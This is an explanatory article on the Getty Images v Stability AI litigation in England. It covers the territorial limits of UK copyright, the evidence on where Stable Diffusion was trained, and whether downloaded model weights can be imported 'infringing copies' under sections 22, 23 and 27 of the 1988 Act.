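# Getty Images v Stability AI and the territorial limits of UK copyright

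## The case and the rule that UK copyright covers acts in the UK

*Getty Images v Stability AI* is an English lawsuit over the training of Stable Diffusion, an AI model that generates pictures from written descriptions. In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which released the model, alleging that Stability had copied millions of Getty's photographs without permission to train it. Getty dropped this allegation near the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, which concerned the finished model. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in 2026.

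Location mattered because UK copyright is territorial, so only acts that the law treats as taking place in the UK infringe it. Developers train most generative models outside the UK and then bring them to the UK market, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*. A British photographer whose pictures were used to train such a model therefore needs a legal basis for applying UK law to it, and Getty tried several.

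### The parties and the model

The Getty group, which dates from 1995, licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites offer hundreds of millions of items, according to the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Every item on the websites carries a Getty Images or iStock watermark until a customer buys a licence. Each also has a caption and other descriptive data, and Getty argued that this makes its collection especially useful for machine learning. Getty has its own image generator, which it launched with the chip company Nvidia in 2023 and trained on its licensed library.

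Six claimants brought the case. Five belong to the Getty group: a New York company, an Irish one, two English ones and the Canadian partnership behind iStock. The sixth is the company of Thomas Barwick, an American photographer who supplies Getty with pictures and film on exclusive terms.

Stability AI Limited, the only defendant, was incorporated in England and Wales on 4 November 2019. Stable Diffusion grew out of academic research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability gave two of the researchers access to cloud computing, and the first public versions appeared in August 2022. Version 2.0 followed that November, and a series called XL in 2023. Users could download most versions and run them on their own computers. They could also use a hosted service, such as Stability's website DreamStudio, where the model runs on the company's computing system and the user receives only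 the pictures. Two months after the first release, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users.

Stable Diffusion is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations. A large set of numbers, the model weights, determines how those calculations turn an input into an output. The weights start as random values. During training, the developers feed the network enormous numbers of captioned images, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on a task the developers have chosen. Running the finished model is called inference. Stable Diffusion starts with an image of random noise and removes a little noise at a time, guided by the user's written prompt, until a picture matching the prompt remains. The High Court accepted that inference needs no training data and that the model stores none. The training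 images still affect the result indirectly, because they determined the weights.

Training Stable Diffusion required copying images. All versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset assembled by a German non-profit organisation. The dataset consists of 5.85 billion web links to images, paired with captions, so anyone training on it must first download the images. According to Stability, its process stored a copy of each image in cloud storage, then fetched the images and made temporary copies in the memory of the training processors. Stability accepted that at least some of these images came from Getty's websites. It also agreed not to dispute, for the purposes of the case, that 17 particular works were used to train versions 1.4, 2.0 and XL. The parties disagreed widely about how many Getty images Stability had used, but Getty did not have to prove that copying had happened somewhere.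 Its difficulty was showing that the copying had happened in the UK.

### What section 16 covers

Section 16(1) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA), the main UK copyright statute, gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to do certain acts "in the United Kingdom". These are copying the work, issuing copies to the public, renting or lending it, performing or showing it in public, communicating it to the public (which includes putting it online) and adapting it. Anyone who does one of these acts, or authorises someone else to do it, without the owner's licence infringes the copyright. Taking a substantial part of the work is enough.

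Section 17 defines copying broadly, to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means and making transient copies. On that wording, an image held in a processor's memory for a fraction of a second during training is a copy. Whether making that copy infringes depends on whether a statutory exception applies and whether the copying took place in the UK.

Suppose an engineer in London downloads a copyright photograph to a server in London without the owner's permission. That is copying in the UK, and it infringes UK copyright unless an exception applies. If a colleague in Virginia downloads the same photograph to a server there, the exclusive right in section 16 does not extend to that copy. The owner may well have a claim under American copyright law, but that would be a separate right with its own exceptions.

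It did not help Getty much that Stability is an English company. An English court can hear a claim against an English company, but section 16 applies to acts in the UK, and an English company can make copies abroad. Early in the case, Stability argued that all the computing resources used for training had been abroad and that copyright and database rights are territorial, according to *High Court allows Getty Images' IP dispute with Stability AI* in The Global Legal Post. Both sides agreed that Stability had its principal place of business in the UK and employed some of its development team there. These facts are evidence of where copying might have happened, but they do not establish that a copy was made in the UK.

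The word "authorises" does not obviously extend the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* to copying abroad either. Copyright restricts only acts in the UK, so on the natural reading a manager in London who orders the download in Virginia has authorised something that the Act does not restrict. The case of an engineer in London who controls the server in Virginia is harder, because sections 16 to 21 contain no test for where an electronic copy takes place when the person and the machine are in different countries.

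### Primary and secondary infringement

The rules so far concern primary infringement, which means doing one of the acts in section 16 or authorising someone else to do it. Under sections 22 and 23, a person commits secondary infringement by importing an infringing copy into the UK other than for private and domestic use, or by possessing it in the course of business, selling it or distributing it.

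Secondary infringement depends on the person's state of mind. An importer is liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the thing they imported was an infringing copy. There must also be a thing to import, which the statute calls an "article". By contrast, someone who copies a photograph in London infringes even if they honestly believed they had permission, since section 16 does not require knowledge.

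Secondary infringement is useful to claimants challenging foreign training because the copying and the unlawful act can happen in different countries. If the company in Virginia prints the photograph on a thousand posters and ships them to a shop in London, the copying takes place in Virginia but the import takes place in the UK. Section 27(3) allows a court to treat the posters as infringing copies if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty wanted the court to treat Stable Diffusion like the posters, although no photograph is visible in a model's weights.

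### The claims Getty brought

Getty served its particulars of claim on 12 May 2023, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the courts*. Getty made six claims, and each depended on something happening in the UK.

| Claim | What Getty alleged | Where the act had to take place | At the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development | Stability copied millions of Getty's images to train the model | The copying had to take place in the UK | Dropped |
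| Outputs | Some generated images reproduced substantial parts of Getty's works | The reproduction, or its communication to the public, had to take place in the UK | Dropped |
| Database right | Stability extracted content from Getty's database | The extraction had to take place in the UK | Dropped |
| Secondary infringement | Stability imported or dealt in a model that was an infringing copy | The import or dealing had to take place in the UK, but the making could be abroad | Still live |
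| Trade marks | Some generated images bore Getty Images or iStock watermarks | The use of the marks had to take place in the UK | Still live |
| Passing off | The same watermarks misled people about a connection with Getty | The misrepresentation had to affect trade in the UK | Still live |

The training claim was central to the case. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Getty alleged that during development Stability had downloaded its pictures and the data attached to them onto servers or computers in the UK. The database claim relied on much the same events. Database right protects the investment in assembling a collection, separately from the copyright in each picture. CMS's *High Court dismisses summary judgment application in Getty Images v Stability AI* records Getty's allegation that training involved extracting works from its database in the UK. If the downloading had all happened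 abroad, both claims were at risk.

The claims about outputs and watermarks had a stronger connection with the UK, because people there could access the generated images wherever the model had been trained. But the watermark claims were for trade mark infringement and passing off, which are not part of copyright law and protect Getty's name and reputation rather than its photographs. A finding that a British user received a picture with a garbled Getty watermark would not determine whether Stability was entitled to train on the original.

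### From the claim to the appeal

Getty issued the claim on 16 January 2023. That July, Stability asked the court to throw out the training and secondary infringement claims without a trial, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused. She heard the case on twelve days between 9 and 30 June 2025, with evidence from 19 witnesses. The parties began the trial with a list of 57 issues.

Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped half of its claims, and the High Court recorded a different reason for each. Getty dropped the training claim because it acknowledged that there was no evidence of training and development in the UK. It dropped the outputs claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence, so Getty already had most of what a court order would have given it. The database claim was so closely tied to those two that it could not continue without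 them. Only the first reason is about territory. Because Getty dropped the outputs claim, the judge never had to decide whether a generated image infringed copyright.

That left the judge with the trade mark and passing off claims and one copyright question. Getty made a large concession on copyright by not contending that Stable Diffusion was itself a copy of any of its photographs or stored copies of them. It argued that the model was still an infringing copy under section 27(3), because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The copyright claim, which had started with the downloading of millions of pictures, now depended on the meaning of "article" and "infringing copy".

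Both sides had presented the dispute as very important, one for the creative industries and the other for AI developers. The judge agreed that the balance between them mattered to society, but she warned at the start of her judgment that she could rule only on the "diminished" case before her and would not consider issues that Getty had abandoned. In the judgment, dated 4 November 2025, she rejected the secondary infringement claim but found partly for Getty on trade marks. Press Gazette reported that she described her findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

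On 16 December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. In that ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she said the appeal raised a pure question of law that no court had considered before. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in 2026, in the same week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

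In the December ruling, the judge also dismissed the primary copyright and database claims that Getty had dropped, but insisted that the order state that Getty had fought them as far as closing submissions and then abandoned them. She wanted to prevent anyone, in the UK or elsewhere, from later suggesting that the court had adjudicated on them. No English court has therefore decided in this case whether training a model on copyright works without a licence infringes copyright, even when the training happens in the UK. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) makes the same observation and concludes that UK copyright law will not reach AI companies that train abroad. For primary infringement, that conclusion follows from section 16, provided that all the copying takes place abroad. It is less secure for the finished model, because Getty took the question of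 whether UK law can reach a model when it arrives in the country to the Court of Appeal.

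## Where Stable Diffusion was trained and why the training claim was dropped

Getty's training claim could succeed only if Stability, or someone for whom it was legally responsible, had copied Getty's photographs in the UK. Different people and organisations built Stable Diffusion in several stages, so Getty had to identify at least one stage that involved such copying.

### Where the copying took place

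The project began in Germany. In December 2021 the Munich and Heidelberg researchers published a paper on latent diffusion, a way of generating images that needs less computing power because it works on compressed versions of pictures. They released their own trained model the next day. Both sides agreed that Stability was not responsible for that model, but the first version of Stable Diffusion was based on its design.

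LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled the training dataset, is registered in Hamburg. It extracted the addresses of images and their attached text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It announced the full list on 31 March 2022. Some of this work may have happened on computers outside Germany, because LAION publicly thanked Stability for providing computing resources to produce the dataset, and Stability rented those resources from Amazon.

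Next, someone downloaded the pictures at those addresses, a step engineers call materialisation. This was the copying that mattered most to Getty. According to the High Court's final judgment, Stability said the downloading, the storage and the temporary copying in graphics chips all happened on a cluster of computers it rented from Amazon Web Services. The judge described the cluster as outside the UK, and Stability's witnesses had earlier said it was in American data centres.

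The two researchers with access to the cluster connected over the internet, so they did not have to be where it was. One of them was Robin Rombach, the lead author of the German paper. According to Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, both lived outside the UK while they used the cluster to produce the first Stable Diffusion. Rombach joined Stability later in 2022 as head of research and worked from Germany.

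Version 2.0 had a stronger British connection. Its developers trained it from scratch on a new dataset. According to its model card, the public document describing it, Stability's DeepFloyd team created that dataset from LAION's list. Three of DeepFloyd's four members lived and worked in the UK.

### Stability's attempt to end the claim in 2023

In July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability first tried to defeat the claim on the basis of where the training took place. It applied for summary judgment, which allows an English court to dismiss, without a trial, a claim that has no real prospect of success. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused the application on 1 December 2023.

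Getty's case on location was thin at that point. In a single paragraph, it alleged that a significant number of Stability's developers lived and worked in the UK and asked the court to infer that Stability had downloaded training images there, but it did not identify any particular download. The law firm Freshfields' *High Court refuses Stability AI's application for summary judgment* called location a vital element of the claim and said Getty would eventually have to prove it.

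Stability answered with evidence from its managers, which the judge reviewed in the High Court's 2023 decision. Mostaque said he was "confident" that no employee based in the UK had ever worked on developing or training Stable Diffusion. He had ruled some people out by their job titles and asked his staff to check with the others, but he did not tell the court what they answered. In a second statement, he had to address six more people in the UK. The chief financial officer, Peter O'Donoghue, had checked the Amazon bills and said all the processing for training took place in American regions. He added that Stability's Notting Hill office had ordinary laptops and no racks of graphics processors.

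*A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the judge thought this evidence gave "strong support" to a finding that no training or development took place in the UK. But she found gaps in it. In an August 2022 interview, Mostaque talked about Stable Diffusion and then about programmers from Russia and Ukraine whose UK residency Stability had "fast tracked". He also said that some of the people behind LAION were Stability employees. He did not explain either remark in his witness statements. The judge also saw some evidence that Mostaque, who lived in London, might have worked on the model, although he denied it.

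The Amazon bills also included small charges for data transfers involving Amazon's London region, and O'Donoghue had "yet to determine exactly what they relate to". Getty's technical expert, Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said the transfers could cover a large number of images. He also thought the developers had probably used both local computers and cloud services. A witness for Stability disputed that this would have saved money, but did not deny that the developers had used local computers.

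The dates were also in doubt. Mostaque said work on Stable Diffusion began in late May 2022, three months before its public release. In Farid's experience, a model of this type usually needs nine months or more of development before the final training stage. Mostaque had also told an interviewer in January 2023 that Stability's work on image and other models had started about 14 months earlier. If Stability had begun before May 2022, its evidence about who worked on the model might not cover the whole period. A confidential document also suggested that Stability had used other computers before it moved to Amazon's. Stability's barrister told the court that those computers were in the United States as well, but Stability had filed no evidence of this.

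None of this proved that a download took place in the UK, but Getty did not yet need proof. On an application for summary judgment, a court must consider what evidence is likely to emerge before the trial. Stability held nearly all the evidence about its own staff and computers, and Getty probably had no access to it, according to D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges*. The judge expected Stability to produce more information about the London transfers, the LAION staff, the Russian and Ukrainian programmers and the work of each member of its UK development team. She let the claim go to trial because that information might affect the outcome.

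### What Getty found in Stability's documents

In English litigation, each side gives the other the relevant documents it holds at a stage called disclosure. Getty received Stability's documents with parts blacked out in November 2024 and in full in January 2025. There were about 9,000 documents, totalling 78,000 pages, and the trial was due to start in June.

On 4 April 2025, two months before the trial, Getty served a 28-page statement of its case on training and development. In a footnote, it conceded that it no longer alleged that "Final Training" (the main training runs) on the datasets it had identified took place in the UK. Its case now depended on development, which included preparing and testing the datasets before those runs.

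The most substantial of the new allegations concerned the DeepFloyd team. Getty said the team had created LAION-A, a dataset used in the final training of some versions, along with filters for choosing which images to keep. Getty argued that the researchers must have tested the filters by putting together smaller trial datasets and looking at the results on their own screens. As evidence, it relied on an April 2023 presentation in which two of them showed a screenshot of notebook software, which lets programmers write code and see its results in the same document. Getty said this software would probably have saved the images on the user's own computer. If that computer was in the UK and the images included Getty's photographs, somebody had made copies in the UK.

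The two researchers, Mikhail Konstantinov and Daria Bakshandaeva, denied downloading any images from LAION's datasets or working on Stable Diffusion at all. Their denial is hard to reconcile with the version 2.0 model card's thanks to the DeepFloyd team. But a team can filter a list of images on a remote server without saving any to a laptop in London, and Getty had no document showing that anyone had saved images there.

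On 1 May 2025, the High Court judge refused to let Getty rely on these allegations. She rejected Getty's argument that the statement was a voluntary clarification and contained nothing new. A party in an English case must set out the important facts it relies on in advance, so that its opponent can investigate and respond. She said Getty's original paragraph had been "entirely justified" while Stability held all the information, but Getty should have added the details promptly after disclosure. When she heard the application, only 27 working days remained before the trial. That was too little time for Stability to get the fresh evidence it would have needed from its witnesses and perhaps from a new expert on notebook software.

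The judge excluded the DeepFloyd allegations mainly because Getty raised them too late, but she also doubted their substance. She found no support in the documents for the existence of the trial datasets. Other allegations were weaker still. Getty claimed that two people hired in the UK to "curate data" had downloaded images for Stability, but the document it cited showed they were working on datasets belonging to Stability's paying clients. Getty also wanted to rely on a project to have another company label images, but it did not know whether the project had gone beyond a trial.

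Getty kept the right to question witnesses about the documents. But before the hearing it had withdrawn an allegation that viewing and caching images in the UK infringed copyright, so the trial would not test whether someone in London makes a UK copy by looking at training images on a foreign server.

### Why Getty gave up

By June 2025 Getty needed Stability's witnesses to make admissions under cross-examination. They largely stuck to their evidence, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis of the trial (2025). They maintained that all the work took place on cloud servers outside the UK. They said they would have had no need to download the datasets to computers in the UK, and that those computers were not powerful enough for training or development.

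Stability's evidence had weaknesses. The judge later wrote that Konstantinov "was not a candid witness". An IT specialist accepted that his search for laptops available to Stability in the UK was flawed. The company's head of data strategy had joined only in October 2023 and knew little about the datasets used to train the earlier models. Stability decided not to call Richard Vencu, who had worked on its training infrastructure from February 2022, although it had seemed likely to call him until the day before he was due to testify. Neither Mostaque nor Stability's chief technical officer, Tom Mason, gave evidence at the trial.

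If a party fails to call a witness, an English judge can sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that the witness's evidence would have harmed that party. Taylor Wessing thought Getty would have struggled to obtain one, given how critical the judge had been of its speculative allegations in May. In closing, Getty did ask her to draw inferences from the absence of Mostaque and Mason. She refused, partly because Getty had not tried to find out whether they were available and had not explained in detail what they could have said.

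Getty also could not have proved its claim just by discrediting Stability's witnesses, because it bore the burden of proof. Even if the judge disbelieved an engineer's denial, Getty still needed evidence that the engineer had downloaded a photograph in London, and it had none.

Getty said in a letter of 20 June 2025 that its decision to abandon the claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence". The decision became widely known when closing arguments began the following Wednesday, as AP's *Getty drops copyright allegations in UK lawsuit against Stability AI* reported. Getty still insisted that the copying had happened. But in its closing submissions, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it complained that no Stability witness could describe the training process from start to finish. The only evidence about location was "that these acts occurred outside the jurisdiction".

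Taylor Wessing found no "smoking gun" connecting the activities to the UK, and thought it quite possible that no infringement had taken place there. That seems a safe conclusion for the main training runs, which Stability's financial evidence placed in the United States and which Getty had already stopped claiming took place in the UK. The conclusion is less certain for the preparation of the datasets, because the court never fully examined the DeepFloyd allegations. Even if a researcher in London had saved some of Getty's pictures to a laptop, the infringement would have been the making of those copies, and UK copyright still would not have covered the training runs in the United States.

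The database claim failed for the same reason. Getty relied on the same paragraph about UK developers to show where the extraction happened, so without a download in the UK it could not prove an extraction there. Getty's second database claim, about the generated images, depended on the outputs claim, which Getty dropped at the same time.

### A dismissal without a ruling

The High Court made no finding on where Stable Diffusion was trained. Getty acknowledged that there was no evidence of training and development in the UK. At one point in the final judgment, the judge went further and wrote that it was now accepted that the training had not taken place there. Stability had always said that it trained the model on the Amazon cluster abroad, but it had not asked the court to declare this, so she did not need to decide the point.

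In rejecting Getty's request for additional damages, the judge said that Getty might be able to pursue such a case "in the jurisdiction where the model was in fact trained", according to Press Gazette. The remark is better read as reflecting what the parties no longer disputed than as a finding, because she stated explicitly that she was making no finding on location.

In a December 2025 High Court ruling, the judge dismissed the abandoned claims rather than treating them as discontinued, because Getty had pursued them "at vast expense" and through substantial cross-examination. Since the order records that Getty had abandoned the claims, the dismissal does not stop a different photographer with evidence of a download in London from bringing the same kind of claim.

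Such a photographer might have a strong case. Stability's main defences to the training claim were that it had not downloaded or stored the datasets in the UK, and that it was not responsible for some early versions of Stable Diffusion. According to Taylor Wessing, the parties did not separately dispute whether the downloads counted as copying, or whether the exception for temporary copies protected them. The firm thought neither argument was likely to have helped Stability on these facts. The UK courts have not resolved whether training on copyright works infringes, according to Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*. A developer that trains a model in London therefore cannot rely on the dismissal of Getty's claim as evidence that its training is lawful.

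### The costs and Getty's call for transparency

*Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reported that each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025. Some of this went on preliminary disputes. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims*, by Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, reported ten hearings before the trial.

In the High Court's costs ruling of 17 December 2025, the judge held that Stability was the overall winner because Getty had lost or abandoned most of its claims. Getty accepted that it had to pay Stability's costs of those claims, but argued that if either side was the winner, it was Getty, because it had succeeded in part on trade marks.

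The judge estimated that the trade mark claim accounted for 17.5% of the cost of the litigation and deducted that share from what Stability could recover. She deducted about 13% more to give Getty three-quarters of its own costs on that claim, bringing the total reduction to 30.6%. On costs of £7 million, Stability would be entitled to about £4.9 million, although a specialist costs judge could still reduce that figure.

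Getty responded by calling on governments to make AI developers disclose what they train their models on. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, had expected the collapse of the training claim to strengthen such demands. She asked how smaller creators could prove a case if a company of Getty's size could not. Her argument has some force, because Getty saw Stability's documents only after nearly two years of litigation.

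Stability presented the outcome as a victory, saying the judgment "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025). This overstated the result, because the court had decided nothing about the training. The statement also did not answer Getty's argument about disclosure. Developers do have reasons to keep some information about their models confidential. The court heard parts of the evidence in private, and the judge allowed Stability two very minor redactions to the published judgment to protect a technical trade secret.

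A duty to publish a list of training images would have solved only part of Getty's problem. Stability had already agreed not to dispute that 17 of Getty's works were used in training, but Getty lacked evidence of who had downloaded the images and where they did so. In its April 2025 statement, Getty accused Stability of failing to keep detailed records, but the judge excluded that allegation because Getty had not specified what was missing. For a claimant in Getty's position, the most useful rule would require developers to record where they download, store and process their training data. If such records had shown that all the copying took place in the United States, Getty would still have lost its training claim, but it could have found this out much sooner and for far less money.

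## How UK law treats things copied abroad and then imported

When Getty dropped its training claim, it kept its secondary infringement claim, which concerned the import of the finished model. That claim could succeed even if Stability had made every copy in the United States. Parliament wrote the import rules with goods such as records and books in mind, so the High Court had to decide how they apply to a file that people download.

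### The test for an imported infringing copy

Three sections of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* work together. Section 22 covers importing an infringing copy, section 23 covers later dealings such as selling or distributing it, and section 27 defines an infringing copy. They require a claimant to show that:

1. the thing in question is an "article";
2. someone has imported it into the UK, or proposes to;
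3. making it in the UK would have infringed the copyright in the claimant's work;
4. the defendant imported it or dealt with it in one of the ways listed in sections 22 and 23, without the copyright owner's licence;
5. the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

Suppose a factory abroad presses CDs of an album without permission from the British label that owns the copyright, and a London wholesaler buys them. A CD is plainly an article, and the discs enter the UK in a shipping container. If the factory had pressed them in the UK, it would have copied the recording without a licence, so the third condition is met. The wholesaler imports the discs to sell to shops. If they were suspiciously cheap and came with no sign of a licence, the wholesaler probably had reason to believe they were pirated. The label can then sue the wholesaler and any shop that sells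 the discs with the same knowledge, even though the shop imported nothing. But it cannot use UK copyright law to sue the factory for pressing them.

Under the third condition, the hypothetical making test, a court considers whether making the goods would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. The law needs this test because making goods abroad does not infringe UK copyright. If only the actual making counted, a pirate could avoid the rule by moving a disc factory to Calais and shipping the discs back.

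The court applies UK law as if the copy had been made in the UK, so it does not matter whether the copying was lawful where it happened. For a model trained in the United States, the US fair use doctrine would therefore be irrelevant at this step. The court would instead have to decide whether a UK exception would have permitted the same copying.

The rule is still territorial, because the defendant breaks it by importing infringing copies into the UK or dealing in them there. Parliament chose not to extend it to exports. In December 1987 Lord Morton of Shuna proposed making it an infringement to export infringing copies. The minister, Lord Beaverbrook, replied that such copies might be lawful in other countries and that UK law should not try to control their release there, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill [HL]*.

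This test is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion's weights. An imported CD easily meets the first two conditions, but versions 1.1 to 1.4 of the model can be downloaded as a 3.44-gigabyte file without shipping a physical object. It is therefore less clear whether the weights are an article and whether downloading them is importing them.

For the third condition, the court had to imagine that Stability's rented computers were in the UK. Stability would then have stored Getty's photographs and copied them into the processors' memory in the UK, so Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed. The High Court rejected this argument because the weights had never contained a copy of a photograph. That was enough to defeat the claim, but the judge also ruled on the other conditions and largely agreed with Getty on them.

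Getty also had to prove its rights in the photographs. It abandoned its claims on four of the 17 sample works that Stability had agreed not to dispute using. Two others showed storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Australia. The High Court found that Getty had not proved it owned them, because it could not show that the photographer worked for the Getty company it had named as his employer.

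### The 1956 Act and CBS v Charmdale

The hypothetical making test is older than the 1988 Act. Section 16 of the *Copyright Act 1956* applied it to sound recordings, films and broadcasts. Importing an article infringed copyright if the importer knew that making it "in the place into which it is so imported" would have been an infringement. Record companies used this section against foreign pressings. In December 1979 the High Court barred a dealer, until a full trial, from importing records that a Portuguese plant had made for Polygram, as the ECJ's judgment in *Polydor v Harlequin* (1982) describes.

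Section 16 did not specify who the court should imagine making the article. The choice makes no difference for pirated CDs, because neither the factory nor the importer has a licence. But it mattered in a case that Mr Justice Browne-Wilkinson heard a few weeks before the Polygram order. An American company had given CBS United Kingdom an exclusive licence to make and sell recordings. Charmdale then imported records that the American company had made in the United States, according to ICLR's *CBS United Kingdom Ltd. v. Charmdale Record Distributors Ltd* (1979).

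CBS United Kingdom could not stop the imports because the American company would not have infringed its own copyright by pressing its records in the UK, though it might have broken its promise to CBS United Kingdom.

The same reasoning appears in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Euro-Excellence Inc. v. Kraft Canada Inc.* (2007), which concerned Toblerone and Côte d'Or chocolate bars. Two European Kraft companies owned the Canadian copyright in the logos on the wrappers. Their Canadian subsidiary, which held an exclusive licence, sued a rival that was importing genuine bars from Europe. Four of the nine judges held that the European companies would not have infringed by producing the logos in Canada, so the imports did not infringe either. The other five thought an exclusive licensee could sue the copyright owner. But three of those five rejected the claim because the logos were incidental to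 the chocolate, so the Canadian company lost.

The British Parliament reversed *Charmdale* in 1988. Under section 27(3), an imported article is also an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have been "a breach of an exclusive licence agreement" relating to the work. Publishers wanted this because British and American houses often divide the rights to the same book. The Earl of Stockton complained that a separate exception for European trade would still let American editions in through the Netherlands (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 23 February 1988 vol 493 cc1129-93*, 1988). A version of that exception survives in section 27(5), for goods that the copyright owner has put on the market in the European Economic Area or allowed someone else to sell there. The exception would not help Stability, because Getty never agreed to the release of the weights.

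Parliament has not specified in section 27(3) who the imagined maker is, whereas Australia's *Copyright Act 1968* (AustLII, 1968) expressly refers to making by the importer. Lord Morton pointed out in 1987 that lower courts in the UK had looked to the foreign manufacturer, while Australian law and the New Zealand courts looked to the importer. Lord Beaverbrook thought the importer was "the appropriate test in most cases", but he was not confident that it would always give the right result and promised to consider the point further.

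The uncertainty did not affect Getty's case, because neither Stability nor the people who downloaded the model had a licence to train it on Getty's photographs. It could matter when a developer trains a model abroad under a licence that would also cover training in the UK. That licence protects everyone who later deals in the model if the court imagines the developer making it, but not necessarily if the court imagines a British importer making it, because the importer may have no licence.

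The 1988 Act also made it easier to prove a defendant's state of mind. Under the 1956 Act, the claimant had to prove actual knowledge. In *Hoover plc v George Hulme (Stockport) Ltd* (1982), Mr Justice Whitford said the court was not concerned with what a reasonable man would have known. Lord Beaverbrook told the Lords that proving guilty knowledge could be so difficult and costly that it discouraged people from suing. The new phrase "reason to believe" would also catch defendants who were neglectful or turned a blind eye. Lord Morton wanted the test to be what would be "obvious to a reasonable person in the circumstances", but the Lords voted against him by 64 to 40.

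The import rule in section 16 of the 1956 Act referred only to an "article" and its "making". The 1988 Act requires the article to be an "infringing copy", although it still defines that phrase by how the article was made. This change turned out to be important for AI because the older wording, which does not include the word "copy", would have been easier for Getty to apply to a model.

### Whether an article can be intangible

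The Act does not define "article". Stability argued that it means a physical object, so a model distributed over the internet could not be one. On that reading, the import rules would cover a hard drive containing the weights but not a download of the same file.

Stability relied partly on a legal dictionary, *Stroud's*, which lists statutes and cases that use the word "article". Stability said none of them applied it to intangible information. It also argued that the acts in sections 22 and 23, such as importing and possessing, only make sense for physical things. In a case about imported shoes, a judge had said that importation happened when the goods physically arrived in the country. In other cases, courts had held that nobody can possess intangible information the way they possess an object.

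Getty replied that "article" is a very general word, also used for a news article or an article of a constitution. The Act applies the word to an infringing copy, and a copy can be electronic. Getty also saw no reason why people could not import, possess, sell or distribute an electronic file.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty. She thought the meaning of "article" was unclear on its own and depended on the words around it. Since sections 22 and 23 concern an article that is an infringing copy, she first asked whether an infringing copy could be intangible. She turned to section 17, under which copying includes storing a work electronically in "any medium", a phrase she thought could hardly be broader.

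In 1988, electronic storage meant objects such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. The judge applied the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts generally interpret an Act in the light of later changes, including new technology, even if Parliament could not have foreseen them. A court may apply old words to new facts of the same kind, but it may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done. The judge decided that cloud storage was the same kind of thing as older electronic storage and that covering it served the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already held, in a different context, that saving a work in the cloud reproduces it.

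Stability pointed out that Parliament knew about electronic copies in 1988 and could have mentioned them in the import rules. The judge said this argument missed the point, because on Stability's own case intangible storage did not exist in 1988, so Parliament could not have deliberately left it out. She also dismissed the cases about shoes and possession, because none concerned the meaning of these words in sections 22 and 23.

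The judge wrote that the cloud stores copies "with no physical instantiation", which is questionable because cloud companies keep their customers' files on physical drives in data centres. Stability could argue that there is always a physical object and that it stays abroad when someone downloads a file. The judge's stronger reason for her conclusion does not depend on how the cloud works. If "article" covered only physical objects, authors would lose this protection whenever people made and traded copies electronically. For example, a pirate could avoid the import rules by sending an album as a file instead of on a disc.

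Stability also wanted the judge to read what ministers had told Parliament about sections 22 and 23. English courts do this only if the statute is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to absurdity, and if the ministers' statements are clear. The judge found no ambiguity. She also doubted that the statements were clear enough, because they seemed to focus on broadcasts and cable programmes.

The parliamentary debates give Stability some support. In December 1987 two peers, Lord Lloyd of Kilgerran and Lord Mottistone, proposed amendments to extend the import rules to works that arrive as electronic signals, so that the rules were "not limited to physical articles". According to the UK Parliament record, Lord Beaverbrook acknowledged that works could enter the country this way but called the amendments unnecessary. He said the sender was abroad and beyond the reach of UK law, and that anyone in the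 UK who recorded the signal on tape or in a computer's memory would be making a copy, which was already primary infringement.

Lord Beaverbrook's answer works for a downloaded album, because the person who saves it copies the music. But saving a model whose weights contain no copy of the photographs used to train it would not copy any photograph, so the photographer could not rely on the primary infringement rules. Lord Beaverbrook was not considering files of that kind, and his speech does not show whether Parliament would have wanted the import rules to cover them.

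### Downloads as imports

The judge had rejected the claim on the law, so she did not need to make findings about imports or knowledge. She made brief findings anyway, in case a higher court disagreed with her interpretation of "infringing copy".

Stability had made the weights of version 2 and several XL versions available on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The judge found that downloading these weights to a computer in the UK counted as importing them, because she had ruled that an article could be intangible. A witness, Mr Auerhahn, agreed in cross-examination that there would have been many downloads to UK computers, and the judge thought there might have been millions. Stability did not dispute this in its closing submissions.

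The judge said it made no difference that users, not Stability, imported the weights, because under section 27(3) the person who has imported the article, or proposes to, need not be the defendant. A student who downloads the weights for private use at home is not liable under section 22, but the download still brings the weights into the UK. Getty could then rely on section 23 against Stability for distributing them.

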